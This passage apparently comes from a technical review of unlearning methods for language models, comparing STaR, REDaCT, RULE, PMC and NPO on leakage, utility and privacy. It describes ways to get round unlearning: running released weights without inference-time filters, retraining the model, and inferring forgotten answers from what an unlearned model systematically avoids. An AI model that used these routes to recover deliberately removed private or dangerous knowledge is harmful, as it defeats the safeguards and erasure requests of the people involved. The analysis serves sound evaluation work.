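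Zhou and colleagues tested full, short and empty thinking. Their worst-case score was 0.70 on the smallest forget set and 0.67 on the largest, so the most revealing answers had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.30 to 0.33. That similarity may not reflect any leakage, because in *R-TOFU* even a model that never learned about the authors had a word overlap of 0.40. STaR's answer-forgetting score also fell only from 0.88 to 0.82 when they reworded the questions. However, they did not draw repeated random answers.

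STaR took half an hour on the benchmark, compared with six to nine hours for the training methods. Its reported utility of 0.93 to 0.95 is harder to accept, because Maccoby and Wang measured 0.79 for a model fine-tuned on the same data before any unlearning, and a filter that leaves the weights unchanged shouldn't improve a model's general knowledge. The two studies may have calculated utility differently. The original model's score under the STaR measure would help show whether they did.

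REDaCT, by Maccoby and Wang, lets the model write its trace and then checks each sentence with a small classifier, which also reads the question and up to two preceding sentences. When the classifier finds a leak, REDaCT deletes that sentence and everything after it, then inserts 16 learned vectors into the model's input, which act like invisible words that steer the model towards a refusal. The model continues from there, and REDaCT repeats the check up to three times. It also checks the final answer.

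With greedy decoding and full thinking, no final answer leaked on any of the three forget sets, and the Llama model refused every forget-set question coherently. Utility fell by at most 0.016. On the largest forget set, one regeneration was always enough, and responses took 5.9% longer. The method also prevented all answer leaks on indirect questions, which each drew on about three forgotten facts.

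The main test was easier than real use in one respect. Maccoby and Wang trained the vectors on one trace for each forget-set question. With greedy decoding, the model writes the same trace every time, so REDaCT was probably correcting traces its vectors had been trained on, whereas random sampling would produce new ones.

New traces would also test the classifier more severely. It responded one sentence too late on 2 of the 400 traces in the largest forget set. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in 128 independent traces is

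1 − 0.995¹²⁸ ≈ 47%

The separate check could still keep the forgotten fact out of the final answer, but a user who saw the traces might find it in them. Two misses are too few to estimate the true chance precisely.

### Who controls the decoding

STaR and REDaCT offer no protection if a developer releases the weights, because anyone can run the original model without the filter and get the answers it was supposed to forget. Maccoby and Wang describe REDaCT as mitigation at inference time and say that it deletes nothing from the parameters.

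On a hosted service, users can't remove the filter, and the same checks can run whatever temperature or thinking mode they choose. A service that fails a test could add a filter without retraining the model. But STaR needs a stored copy of the forget set, which may be acceptable for copyrighted text but is awkward when a person has asked a company to erase their data. REDaCT doesn't search the forget set during use, but its classifier and vectors have to be trained with it.

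NPO+ENT, PMC, RULE and R²MU all change the weights, so their effects remain when someone else runs the model, but how well the forgetting holds depends on the settings that person chooses. PMC has the broadest evidence, with results for both repeated sampling and a prefill. The RULE results come from models without a separate thinking mode, at temperatures of up to 1. No published result for PMC or RULE covers full, short and empty thinking together with repeated sampling.

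A user with the weights can also train the model again. Scholten and colleagues leave resistance to relearning for future work, and Reisizadeh and colleagues report no relearning test for RULE.

### Avoiding an answer and not knowing it

RULE's low leakage on TOFU (leak@128 of 0.041) is less conclusive than it looks, because the test closely resembles the training. During training, RULE sampled answers to the test questions and used the test's classifier to find leaks. If the classifier missed a correct answer, RULE wouldn't train against it and the test wouldn't count it. The MUSE-News test used new questions, and leakage there was much higher. The model, the scorer and the material also differed, so the new questions may not be the only reason.

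Another problem is that RULE leaks far less than the retrained reference, which reaches a leak@128 of 0.622 by guessing. A model can avoid nearly all correct guesses only by refusing, writing irrelevant text, or learning which answers to avoid. The paper gives no examples of RULE's answers, so it's unclear which RULE does. Learned avoidance is plausible because the gradient-difference loss makes correct answers less probable and doesn't teach refusals.

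Training a model to avoid the correct answer can reveal that answer. Suppose a model that knows nothing about an author picks evenly among ten genres. In 200 answers, the chance that a particular genre never appears is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. If one genre is missing from an unlearned model's answers while the other nine are common, the missing one is probably correct. Real models don't guess evenly, so an attacker would need to compare these answers with the model's answers about similar authors. If a model always avoids the true answer to a yes-or-no question, the true answer is the opposite of the one it gives.

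Scholten and colleagues tested this idea on 84 multiple-choice questions, using reworded versions of the correct answers. They chose the option the model gave the lowest probability. After NPO, this was often the correct answer when one option had a very low probability. PMC showed no such pattern, although its leak@128 is also far below the reference's. RULE hasn't been tested this way, but it uses gradient difference, which gives some reason to expect the same weakness as in NPO. Kaleem also found evidence of this weakness in NPO, which made forgotten answers far less probable than in models that never learned them.

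For dangerous knowledge, avoidance may be enough. A company that wants to keep users from getting instructions for making a pathogen has no reason to let its model produce them as often as a model that never saw the data would. Scholten and colleagues point out that a model can infer unwanted information from other material, so even a model retrained without that data might reveal too much. Elimination is also of little use for finding long instructions, because there are too many possible texts for the missing one to stand out. Someone might still be able to undo the avoidance, especially if they have the weights.

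Privacy claims need a stricter test. If a company says its model behaves as if it had never seen a person's record, an observer shouldn't be able to distinguish it from a model that never did. RULE fails this test on TOFU because its leak rate is so low that an observer could tell the two models apart. If a model answers questions about most patients but refuses those about one, the refusals also suggest that the company removed that patient's data.

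The STaR experiments show that a model's answers can reveal less of the forgotten content while making it easier to identify which questions the model was meant to forget. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish forget-set outputs from retain-set outputs. With the full method, its AUROC on answers was 0.51, almost exactly chance. When they kept only the strict blocking of forbidden phrases, the answer-forgetting score improved from 0.88 to 0.93, but the AUROC rose to 0.70. Even with the full method, the AUROC on reasoning traces was 0.62 to 0.68.

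Scholten and colleagues object to using a single retrained model as the standard, because training is random and two retrained models can behave differently. They also argue that a model that still leaks under sampling can't yet match one that never saw the data, so reducing those leaks is a necessary step. These are good reasons to prefer several references and to work on leaks that exceed the rate of guessing. But variation between retrained models is unlikely to explain RULE's result on TOFU, where the retrained reference gives a correct answer in a single random sample more than a hundred times as often as RULE does.
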